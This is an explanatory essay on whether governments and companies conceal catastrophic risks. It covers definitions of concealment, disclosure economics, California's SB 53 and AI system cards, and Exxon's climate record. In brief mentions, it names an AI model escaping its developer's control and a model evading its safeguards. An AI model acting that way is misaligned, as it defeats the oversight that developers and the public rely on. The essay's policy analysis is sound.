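# Whether governments and companies conceal catastrophic risks from the public: the evidence on climate change and AI

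## What counts as concealing a catastrophic risk

Governments and companies often learn of a danger before the public does, because they employ the people who study it or because they are creating it themselves. Oil companies employed climate scientists. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models before anyone outside can use them. People in climate policy have long disputed whether such organisations pass on what they find, and the same dispute has begun more recently in AI policy. Critics hold that officials and executives habitually hide or play down the worst of what they know.

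Concealment is hard to check because, when it succeeds, there is nothing to find. The known cases are those where an employee leaked a memo, a court forced a company to open its files, or investigators looked for earlier warnings after a disaster. A count of these cases is therefore a minimum, and it is biased. Archives tend to open after decades, so an old industry will look worse than a young one, and a country with strong courts will look worse than a country without them. If a researcher had a hundred memos from oil companies and three from AI companies, the difference would reflect the ages of the two industries as well as their honesty.

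If missing evidence counted as a sign of successful concealment, no finding could ever count against the charge. Researchers on corporate fraud face the same problem and have found a partial solution. The share of firms that get caught equals the share that cheat multiplied by the chance that a cheat gets caught. Nobody knows that chance directly, but researchers can estimate an upper limit when scrutiny increases for reasons that have little to do with how a particular firm behaved. For example, when the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, new auditors, journalists and short-sellers examined its former clients unusually closely. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2% of firms get caught in ordinary times and 6% under that closer scrutiny. If both groups were equally prone to cheat beforehand, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of the cheats, since even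 intense scrutiny misses some. Catastrophic risks offer few comparisons this clean, but court orders, leaks and outside reviewers with access to confidential files can give a rougher idea of how much ordinary scrutiny misses.

### Catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting damage to a society, or worse. An official who hides a one-in-twenty chance of such harm has concealed a catastrophic risk even if the harm never happens.

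Legal definitions can set a much lower threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets it at a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activity. It would not transfer well to climate change, where much of the harm, such as the loss of a coastline over decades, does not come from a single incident.

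### Six ways of keeping a risk from the public

Suppose a company owns a dam above a town. Its engineers have found cracks and estimate a 2 to 20 per cent chance that the dam will fail within twenty years.

The company could lie by announcing that the engineers found no cracks. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as stating something you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A company that stays silent has not lied under this definition, because it has made no statement. Neither has a company whose spokeswoman denies the cracks in good faith because the engineers' findings never reached her. Deception requires the victim to hold a false belief, which on most accounts the deceiver must have intended. It is a wider category than lying because silence or a carefully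 chosen true statement can also produce a false belief.

Understatement often relies on selecting a true but reassuring fact. The company's press release puts the risk of failure at "as low as 2 per cent", which is accurate but much milder than its own evidence supports. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, distinguishes spin and partial truths from lying, which requires an insincere statement. Understatement can also be innocent, as when cautious engineers leave out the top of their range of estimates because they distrust it.

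The company could also conceal the risk by publishing all its findings late. It receives them in March and releases them in November, after the town has voted to build houses below the dam. By December the public record is complete, and anyone who compares the documents without checking the dates will find nothing wrong.

Redaction, the removal of passages from a document before publication, may or may not show readers that something is missing. If a company blacks out a paragraph about cracks in its dam and writes "withheld for security reasons" beside it, readers know to ask. If it deletes the paragraph and closes up the text, they assume the document is complete. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, a law-review article on government secrets, uses terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele that fit this difference. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that somebody is keeping something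 from them, and deep when they have no idea that there is anything to ask about. Pozen treats the two as ends of a scale. A secret's place on it depends on how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. People who know that something is being withheld can at least sue, file a request for it or move out of the valley below the dam.

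A manager can also avoid learning about a risk, for example by rejecting an engineer's proposal to survey a dam's foundations so that no report will exist. This strategic ignorance is hard to classify, because concealment seems to require knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. On one definition he has deceived her, because he got her to believe something false that he did not himself believe. The dam's owner does much the same if it tells the town that "no study has found a weakness in the foundations" while hiding its suspicion and its decision not to survey them.

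The last possibility is declared withholding, in which a government or company says openly that it is keeping something back, and usually why. The company announces that the survey found a serious weakness, but that it will not publish the location because a saboteur could use it. The usual justification is an information hazard, which Nick Bostrom defines in *Information hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

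Concealing a risk means knowing about it and keeping it from people who would want to know, in a way that leaves them with a false picture. Lying, understating the risk, delaying disclosure and redacting without saying so all count when they have that result. Declining to investigate counts only if the actor already had grounds for suspicion and offered the absence of findings as reassurance. Openly withholding information does not count, though it can still be unjustified. A company can also abuse it by calling a weakness "minor" while withholding the details, but the fault is then the understatement, not the withholding.

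### A test for real cases

An episode amounts to concealment if it meets three conditions:

- The actor knew of the risk or believed in it.
- The actor's public account differed from what it knew or believed.
- The difference misled people.

It is hard to establish what an organisation knew. One worried engineer's memo does not show what the company believed, particularly if nine colleagues disagreed with her, and warnings look more obvious after a disaster than before it. *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2016), Chernov and Didier Sornette's study of some 25 disasters, uses "concealment" both for deliberate secrecy or misrepresentation and for information that fails to reach the people who need it because of complexity or miscommunication. Only the first meets the knowledge condition. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a warning was suppressed or overlooked,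 so the useful evidence is whether the people who approved the public account had the finding or had arranged not to receive it. A company conceals a risk if it hides a danger it believes in, even if the danger later proves imaginary, but not if it honestly miscalculates the risk.

A difference between private and public accounts is the easiest condition to document, as long as the statements are about the same risk and from the same period.

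The hardest part of establishing concealment is showing that people were misled. Newspapers may already have reported the cracks in a dam, for example, or nobody may have read the misleading press release. Philosophers also dispute whether keeping people ignorant counts as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hides part of a newspaper so that another person will not learn of a distant earthquake. Some philosophers call this "negative deception", while others reply that the victim has acquired no false belief. The dispute matters less for catastrophic risks, because people who have not heard of a danger usually assume they are safe. People who have heard nothing about the dam assume that it will hold, and silence leaves that false belief in place. The dispute would matter for a subject on which the public had no view, or already feared something worse than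 the truth.

### What "systematic" would require

A list of cases cannot show that concealment is systematic. Twelve proven cover-ups would be a large share of fifteen serious risks but a small share of fifteen hundred, so the claim needs a rate, which requires an estimate of how many risks organisations knew about. It also needs a comparison group, and the best one may be how the same organisation handles good news. If a ministry takes nine months to release every report, a nine-month wait for an alarming one is bureaucracy, but if it releases reassuring reports in three weeks, the difference is a pattern. Chernov and Sornette's collection of cases is valuable for seeing how concealment happens, but it provides neither a rate nor a comparison group. It mostly covers organisations that had disasters, so how much other organisations conceal remains unknown.

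The claim also requires a common mechanism, an incentive or procedure that recurs across cases and lets us predict where the next one will occur. Without that, a high rate of concealment could be a series of unrelated failures.

### The documents and who can change them

Much of the evidence comes from comparing drafts, internal papers and published reports, so it matters who writes each kind of document and who can change it before release.

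The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN-backed panel that assesses climate research for governments. Scientists write its assessments, which generally come in three volumes. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected officers of each working group choose from the nominees. Experts review the first draft, and both governments and experts review the second. Governments then go through the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the authors, until they agree on the wording. According to the IPCC (2024), the authors keep every change consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole rather than line by line. Apart from minor editing, the only changes allowed after that are those that bring the chapters into line with the summary, and the panel must list these in writing.

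Governments have the most control over the summary, which Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes as the IPCC's most widely read and influential product. Hughes also documents the tactics people use in approving it. But the process leaves an unusually full public record. Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, drafts are confidential until the panel accepts a report, and then the panel publishes the review drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

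Governments also commission national climate assessments, and Congress requires a new American one every four years. Hundreds of scientists wrote the 2023 edition with 14 federal agencies, and reviewers included the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026). But the programme that produces the assessment sits within the White House, so a president has more direct control over it than any single government has over the IPCC. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the next edition's roughly 400 volunteer authors, according to MPR News' *White House dismisses authors of major climate report* (2025). In 2026 it proposed amending the 2023 edition.

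Intelligence assessments start out secret. Analysts write them for ministers and senior officials, and more senior analysts edit and approve them. The public sees what agency heads or political leaders choose to release, often a shortened version, and outsiders usually cannot tell what it leaves out.

A system card is the document that a company publishes with a new AI model to report its tests and safeguards. The company's own staff write it, sometimes with contributions from outside testers, and SB 53 does not require anyone else to approve the text. By the time of release, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, an exception that comes close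 to the knowledge condition above. It may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore know that something was withheld, which makes the redactions shallow secrets in Pozen's terms.

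Companies also write their own risk reports, which are periodic arguments about how dangerous their AI models and their own use of them are. Outside reviewers such as METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models and examines companies' risk evidence, can criticise a risk report but cannot rewrite it. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The state's public-records law does not cover these summaries. This is declared withholding by statute, because the duty to submit the summaries is public but hardly anyone outside the company and the office can read them.

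### The rival hypotheses

If organisations hide catastrophic risks, their internal assessments should be more alarming than their public ones. If organisations, or the scientists who advise them, exaggerate the risks, public accounts should be more alarming than the evidence behind them, which is roughly the White House's complaint about the worst-case climate scenarios in the 2023 assessment. If the risks are published but people don't read about them or disregard them, the internal and public accounts should match. At most one of these hypotheses can be true of a particular risk at a particular time, but the same company might exaggerate a distant risk, understate a near one, and fully disclose a third that the public ignores.

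## What incentives predict companies and governments will hide

In the early 1980s, economists began studying when a seller who knows something bad about a product will admit it. They first concluded that the seller almost always will, even if no law requires it. Much of the later work explains why real companies behave differently, and it provides the kind of common mechanism needed to support a claim that concealment is systematic.

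### Why staying silent should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the number, because buyers can count the apples afterwards, but he may say nothing or be vague. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same logic, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

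The same reasoning applies to danger. Suppose each company's product has a danger score from 0 to 100, with every score equally common, and customers pay less for a product the more dangerous they think it is. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume the average, 50, so every company below 50 gains by publishing. Customers then assume that the companies still silent average 75, so those between 50 and 75 gain by publishing too. The average among the rest rises to 87.5, and the process continues until only a company that scores 100 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

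Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything. This result assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, a company that ran forty safety tests but expects readers to look at only ten would publish the ten most reassuring. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the other thirty.

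### Why it often pays anyway

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling is incomplete if disclosure is costly. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the model for companies deciding whether to reveal their value to investors, and it is easily adapted to danger. Suppose that publishing a score harms a company as much as 10 extra points of danger would, because the results help competitors. A company at the cut-off T is indifferent between publishing, which leaves it at T + 10, and joining the silent companies, whose average is (T + 100)/2. The two are equal when T is 80, so companies above 80 stay silent, and customers assume a silent company is at 90. If the cost rises to 20 points, the cut-off falls to 60, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

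According to Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia found in 1990 that companies withhold less when their information is more precise. By that reasoning, a company would be more likely to withhold a loose estimate, such as "a 2 to 20 per cent chance that the dam will fail", than an exact one.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold even information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. One of his explanations is that outsiders do not know whether the manager has any information.

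Suppose that half of the companies have tested their products and half have not. Customers know the proportion but cannot tell which companies are which, and an untested company has no way to prove that it knows nothing. Companies that have tested publish any score below some cut-off T and hide any score above it. The silent group therefore mixes untested companies with companies that are hiding bad results. A company exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so T must equal the average danger of the silent group:

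T = [½ × 50 + ½ × (100 − T)/100 × (100 + T)/2] ÷ [½ + ½ × (100 − T)/100]

The first bracket adds up the danger in the silent group, and the second counts its members. The untested half of the market has an average danger score of 50. In the tested half, a fraction (100 − T)/100 scored above T, with an average of (100 + T)/2. The equation simplifies to T² − 400T + 20,000 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 100 is 200 − √20,000, or about 58.6.

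Customers therefore treat silence as a danger of 58.6. A company that scored 40 publishes its result, while one that scored 90 stays silent and is treated as a 58.6. About 41 per cent of the companies that tested hide their results. About 71 per cent of all companies are silent, and roughly three in ten of those are hiding a result. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, derive the same condition for products that may harm their buyers. They observe that companies with bad results benefit because customers can't distinguish them from companies that know nothing.

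If p is the share of companies that have not tested, the cut-off is 100/(1 + √p). It reaches 100, which is full unravelling, only when p is zero and customers know that every company has tested. If 10 per cent have not tested, the cut-off is 76, and even if only 1 per cent have not, companies above 91 can still hide.

The size of the danger does not affect this result. If scores ran from 0 to 1,000, the same 41 per cent of tested companies would stay silent. Smith proves the equivalent for values that follow a bell curve. The model therefore predicts more hiding where outsiders are unsure what a company knows, as they are with AI, but not just because the risks are catastrophic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and much of this stays undisclosed. Dye's explanation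 weakens once everyone knows that a company has studied a risk, and Smith thinks that disclosure costs are then the likelier reason for silence.

All of this assumes that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested that with 324 people in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or keep quiet, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number. The sender earned more for a high guess and the guesser earned more for an accurate one. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it. About 95 per cent of senders with a 4 or 5 did so, but most of those with a 2 hid it, which earned them more because guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Over 45 rounds, only players who learned the true number after every round and took turns in both roles reached the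 theoretical result.

People get almost no feedback of that kind on catastrophic risks, since a town below a dam learns about the cracks only once, when the dam fails. The players also knew that a number existed, whereas Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a market in which some customers have never heard of the possible harm. They find that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of these customers grows. Jin and colleagues caution that laboratory effects may differ in size in real markets, but both results suggest more hiding than the 58.6 example implies.

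### Choosing not to know

The same numbers explain strategic ignorance. If a company in the half-tested market does not test, customers will treat it as a 58.6. If it does test, it can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so customers will treat it as its true score or as 58.6, whichever is lower. That averages 41.4, so the test is worth about 17 points to the company.

If a law requires companies to publish every result and they obey, a company that tests gets its true score, which averages 50. Customers know that a company that publishes nothing has not tested, so they assume 50 for it too. Testing therefore gains the company nothing on average, and any expense or risk of embarrassment is a reason to skip it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, find the same paradox in their own model, where a seller tests and discloses unless disclosure is mandatory.

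Polinsky and Shavell find a weaker version. In their model, companies under a disclosure duty still gain something from testing, because they can adjust their prices to the result, but they gain less and so test less. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, depending on the costs. A government could avoid the problem by also requiring the right tests, but it would have to know what to test for. Companies may also disobey a disclosure duty. In Dye's (2013) model, they weigh the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

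Strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes whether or not it was careless, removes much of the reason to hide risks. Polinsky and Shavell show that customers who expect full compensation do not care how risky a product is, so the company gains nothing by hiding the risk. But strict liability is weakest for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and money cannot compensate people who have died.

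A company can also run a test that reveals little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose the information they provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. An AI company that reports only that a model "did not reach" a danger threshold is giving a pass/fail result, which doesn't show readers how close the model came.

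### Four kinds of harmful practice

Companies can do more than disclose evidence of risk or stay silent about it. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to categorize the ways a company can keep such evidence from having an effect. The categories below come from that paper, and the cases and AI examples illustrate how each might work.

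- Information generation means influencing what research happens and how. Tobacco companies commissioned skewed studies, as *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) recounts. An AI company could leave out the tests most likely to alarm people, or give testers too little time.
- Information visibility means controlling who sees a finding, inside the company as well as outside. *INDRA* (2026), which describes an AI tool for searching industry archives, assembles a timeline of chemical manufacturers' efforts to suppress evidence that the weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease. An AI company could keep a result within one team, so that the staff who write the system card never learn of it.
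- Perceived credibility is about how far people trust the evidence. The Tobacco Institute, the American industry's lobbying body, ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" that taught employees and allies to deliver cigarette-friendly messages to the public. An AI company could fund sympathetic researchers and question the competence of critics.
- Information acknowledgement concerns whether the company accepts that a finding indicates a risk. In 2000 a trial by the drug company Merck found more heart attacks among patients taking its painkiller Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, and it withdrew Vioxx only in 2004. An AI company could similarly put a worrying result down to a flaw in the test.

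Each practice can have an innocent explanation, since tests do have flaws, critics are sometimes incompetent, and budgets limit research. Companies in other industries had these motives and acted on them, which makes the motives plausible in AI but is not evidence of how AI companies behave. Penalties also discourage hiding risks, though they can take decades to arrive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts the tobacco companies' payments at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years after their settlement. It argues that AI developers with sound safety practices would reduce their exposure to lawsuits by making those practices public.

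Ezell and Bucknall also list seven kinds of reform, including whistleblower protection, limits on confidentiality and mandatory experiments. Mandatory experiments would counter strategic ignorance, because companies could not escape a disclosure duty by not testing.

### Why governments keep quiet

Unravelling is weaker for governments because citizens who distrust a silent ministry cannot easily switch to another one the way customers can switch companies. Officials also have motives for concealment that companies mostly lack.

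One incentive to hide a risk is fear of panic. An official may stay silent to protect people, expecting a frank warning to set off hoarding, bank runs or a stampede. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess criticise the tendency to attribute panic almost entirely to the general public. They propose looking instead at elites, who may fear public panic, cause it or panic themselves. Disaster researchers have generally found mass panic to be rare, but officials who expect it still have a reason to keep a risk secret.

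Governments may also hide risks to avoid blame. A hazard with a 2 per cent chance of striking each year has about an 8 per cent chance of striking during a four-year term. A minister who warns voters and spends public money preparing for a disaster will therefore usually have no visible benefit to point to at the next election. If she says nothing, any disaster will probably happen under a successor. But fear of blame can also encourage warnings, because a minister who ignored a civil servant's memo about the hazard looks worse than one who never received it. She may then publish a vague warning to protect herself, or let officials know that she would rather not receive such memos.

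Security is the most respectable motive for secrecy, and it rests on the idea that some information is dangerous to share. Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper on information hazards separates several kinds. Some data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous without the details, and merely drawing attention to one possibility among many can help an attacker choose. If publishing a weakness would help attackers more than the people at risk, secrecy can save lives, and a policy of publishing everything would be reckless.

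In most cases this argument justifies withholding the details of a danger but not its existence, as when the dam's owner announces a weakness without giving its location. The exception is a danger so little known that mentioning it would itself cause harm. Organisations with something embarrassing to hide can make the same argument. They can then hide among those with good reasons for secrecy, just as companies in Dye's model can hide among untested ones. An independent reader with access to the full document can help tell the two groups apart. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), on models that companies use in-house, suggests publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details to trusted third parties.

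### Reasons to exaggerate

Companies also have some incentives to publicize catastrophic risks. A company that warns that its technology could threaten humanity also implies that the technology is extremely powerful, which can appeal to investors and customers. Warnings can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

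This is probably not the whole explanation. Warnings frighten customers as well as impress them, and they give evidence to regulators and plaintiffs. People with nothing to sell have given the same warnings, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

Still, the marketing theory and the concealment theory can both be true. Unravelling applies only to claims that people can check, and nobody can check a statement that future AI might be catastrophic. Such a statement also implicates the whole industry, so it does little to make one company's product look worse than its rivals'. A report that a company's current model evaded its safeguards last month can be checked, and it makes that company's product look worse. A company that followed its incentives would therefore talk freely about the dangers of AI in general and say little about its own failures.

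Companies' statements to investors offer a partial check on whether they see danger as good advertising. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which American listed companies use to report important events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. A strategy of selling through fear would not produce this pattern, but most companies that file these forms do not train frontier models. The figure also does not prove that companies hid anything, because it does not show how much bad news they had.

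Government agencies gain from threats that justify their budgets. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which was seeking money for bombers and missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the Army and Navy expected. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few. An agency responsible for a hazard might overstate it when asking for money and understate it when asked whether it is under control.

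### What each hypothesis predicts

Because motives are hard to observe, the hypotheses are useful only where they predict different evidence.

| Hypothesis | Internal and public accounts of the same risk | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested concealment | Internal account more alarming | Good news comes out faster than bad; outside reviewers and courts find serious risks that nobody had disclosed |
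| Strategic ignorance | Accounts match, and both say little | Managers reject proposals for obvious tests; testing falls after a disclosure duty begins |
| Secrecy for security | Same level of danger, with technical details missing from the public version | The organisation admits to withholding; reviewers with full access agree with its reasons |
| Exaggeration | Public account more alarming | Warnings are general and cluster around budget requests, fundraising or debates over regulation |
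| Open disclosure | Accounts match, and both are detailed | Bad news comes out as fast as good; reviewers find little that is new |

Strategic ignorance is the hardest of these to tell from honest ignorance, because an organisation that deliberately avoided a test has the same empty files as one that never thought of it. Investigators can tell them apart only if somebody proposed the test and a record survives of who turned it down and why.

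## Oil companies' internal records compared with their public statements

Exxon's records allow the fullest comparison of what a company said privately and publicly about a catastrophic risk, because so many of its old files are now public. In September 2015 InsideClimate News, a non-profit news site, began a series on Exxon's early climate research. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces the series. Its reporters spent eight months interviewing former employees, scientists and officials and reading internal Exxon documents, many of them from 1977 to 1986. In October reporters from Columbia University's journalism school published similar findings in the Los Angeles Times. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, accused the journalists of cherry-picking, posted some of the documents on its website and invited people to read them all.

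### What Exxon's scientists told its managers

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's management committee, which included the chairman and the president, that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. In 1978 he told a wider group of scientists and managers that, by outside researchers' estimates, doubling the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air would warm the planet by 2 to 3°C. He thought the need for hard decisions about energy might become critical within five to ten years. Exxon soon began its own research. It budgeted more than $1 million for a supertanker project to measure how fast the oceans absorb CO2, and in 1980 it assembled a team of climate modellers.

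In 1982 Exxon's environmental affairs staff wrote a primer on climate change for managers and marked it not for distribution outside the company. They mentioned "potentially catastrophic events". Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, quote one example, the melting of an Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by about 5 metres and flood Florida and Washington. The staff also thought it premature to change how people used energy, given the uncertain science and the cost to the world's economies. The staff therefore told managers about a possible catastrophe, but the passage does not show how likely anyone at Exxon thought it was.

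Exxon published climate research in the early 1980s but told its shareholders less about the problem. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran theoretical sciences at Exxon's research laboratories, warned that publishing the results might attract the media because the company's main business added to the problem. He recommended publishing anyway, as an ethical duty, and Exxon's researchers published at least three papers over the next two years. InsideClimate News found that Exxon did not elaborate on the carbon problem in its annual filings with securities regulators during the peak years of the research.

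Exxon changed direction at the end of the 1980s. After oil prices collapsed in the middle of the decade, it cut many jobs, including those of climate researchers. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and his testimony made national news. By 1988 or 1989, one aim of Exxon's communications plan was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Exxon also helped to found the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of companies that opposed limits on emissions. In October 1997, two months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing that there was time to understand the issue better. He said it was "highly unlikely" that acting then instead of twenty years later would much affect temperatures in the mid-21st century.

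### Journal articles and newspaper advertisements

A few striking memos could make almost any company look bad, so Supran and Oreskes, then both at Harvard, tried to avoid selective evidence by counting documents. They collected 187: the internal papers that journalists, archivists and ExxonMobil had made public, the publications on a list that the company offered in its own defence, and "advertorials" from the New York Times, which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces.

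The two researchers then recorded whether each document acknowledged that warming was real and human-caused, doubted it, did both or took no position. One researcher coded every document. Both independently coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position of 89 per cent of them. The IPCC first concluded in 1990 that warming was happening, and in 1995 that humans were causing it. The researchers excused doubt about each point in documents up to the year of the IPCC's conclusion, because doubt was reasonable while the science was young.

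| Kind of document | Dates | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Mixed or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 8 |
| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 12 |
| Internal documents | Nearly all before 1990 | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 23 |

Of the 23 advertorials in the last column, 21 expressed only doubt. About 64 per cent of the advertorials cast doubt on whether people could solve the problem at an acceptable cost, compared with 3 per cent of the peer-reviewed publications. About 24 of the other documents mentioned the risk that limits on emissions would leave fossil fuels unsaleable, but no advertorial did.

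The 80 per cent figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, 3 of the 18 internal documents that take a position acknowledge human-caused warming, 4 doubt it and 11 do both. Exxon's staff typically wrote that more CO2 would probably warm the planet, but that nobody could yet detect the warming. The advertorials said that the warming could not yet be detected, but left out that more CO2 would probably cause it.

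A bigger difficulty is that most of the internal documents date from before 1990 and the advertorials from after 1988, so the two sets barely overlap, and a company may change its mind in ten years. But the science became firmer over that decade, so it is hard to see an innocent reason for growing doubt. The peer-reviewed publications also cover the same years as the advertorials and contradict them. Haroon Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's main climate scientist, contributed to the 1995 IPCC chapter that found a "discernible human influence on global climate". In 1997 alone, the New York Times carried nine advertorials that expressed doubt.

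The clearest contradiction involves Mobil. In 1995 it helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition that rejected climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil told readers that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

Some advertorials were also factually misleading. One from 2000 used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic, to suggest that natural variation might explain global warming. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who produced the data, called this use "very misleading".

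This evidence fits understatement of the risk better than secrecy. Anyone with access to a university library could read what Exxon's scientists thought, but few people did. Other researchers had cited the typical peer-reviewed Exxon paper 21 times, while each advertorial ran in a newspaper with millions of readers and cost about $31,000 in 2016 prices.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil's main defence was that it had never hidden its research. In a press release, ExxonMobil (2015) pointed to decades of publicly available work with universities and the Department of Energy. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), they wrote that their accusation was about what the company told people who do not read journals, and that they had never accused it of hiding its research.

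In 2020 the company's vice president for research and development, Vijay Swarup, also objected to the sample in a comment in the journal that had published the study. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he argued that Greenpeace had cherry-picked the advertorials, which were a tiny fraction of those Mobil had published. He also argued that the researchers had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's files, although the two were separate companies until 1999.

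In response, Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, searched the New York Times archive and screened 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 (72 per cent) expressed doubt, compared with 81 per cent in the original study. Across all years, 51 per cent of such advertisements expressed doubt and 38 per cent acknowledged the warming. Almost all the acknowledgements from 2005 onwards were implicit, as in advertisements about energy efficiency. The fuller sample weakened the original result but did not reverse it, and it suggests that ExxonMobil expressed less doubt in public after the mid-2000s.

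The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies has some force, because most of the internal documents are Exxon's and the 1990s advertorials are Mobil's. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) cites a 1983 Mobil status report in response. In that report, Mobil's staff wrote that doubling CO2 could warm the planet by 3 to 6°F and that, if the estimates were right, seas could rise by 15 to 20 feet and flood many coastal cities. They also noted considerable scientific uncertainty and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. So Mobil knew of the risk, though far fewer documents record its thinking than Exxon's. After the merger, ExxonMobil's advertisements also attacked climate models as unreliable.

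Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University whom ExxonMobil paid to review the study, raised a third objection. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reports her complaint that the people coding the documents knew what the study was testing and had already taken sides. In 2015 Oreskes had answered the question of whether Exxon deliberately misled the public with "Of course they did!" Neuendorf also pointed out, according to InsideSources, that the documents were neither a complete set nor a random sample.

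Her payment is a reason for caution but does not make her wrong. Two researchers who share an opinion can also share a bias, so high agreement between them does not answer the point about blind coding. But the two researchers published the quotations behind every classification, and Swarup did not dispute any of their findings about the 187 documents. A modest bias in coding is also unlikely to produce the gap between 83 and 12 per cent. The sampling problem matters more for the internal files, since only ExxonMobil knows what else it holds. But ExxonMobil itself had posted 22 of the 32 internal documents, so its opponents did not control the selection.

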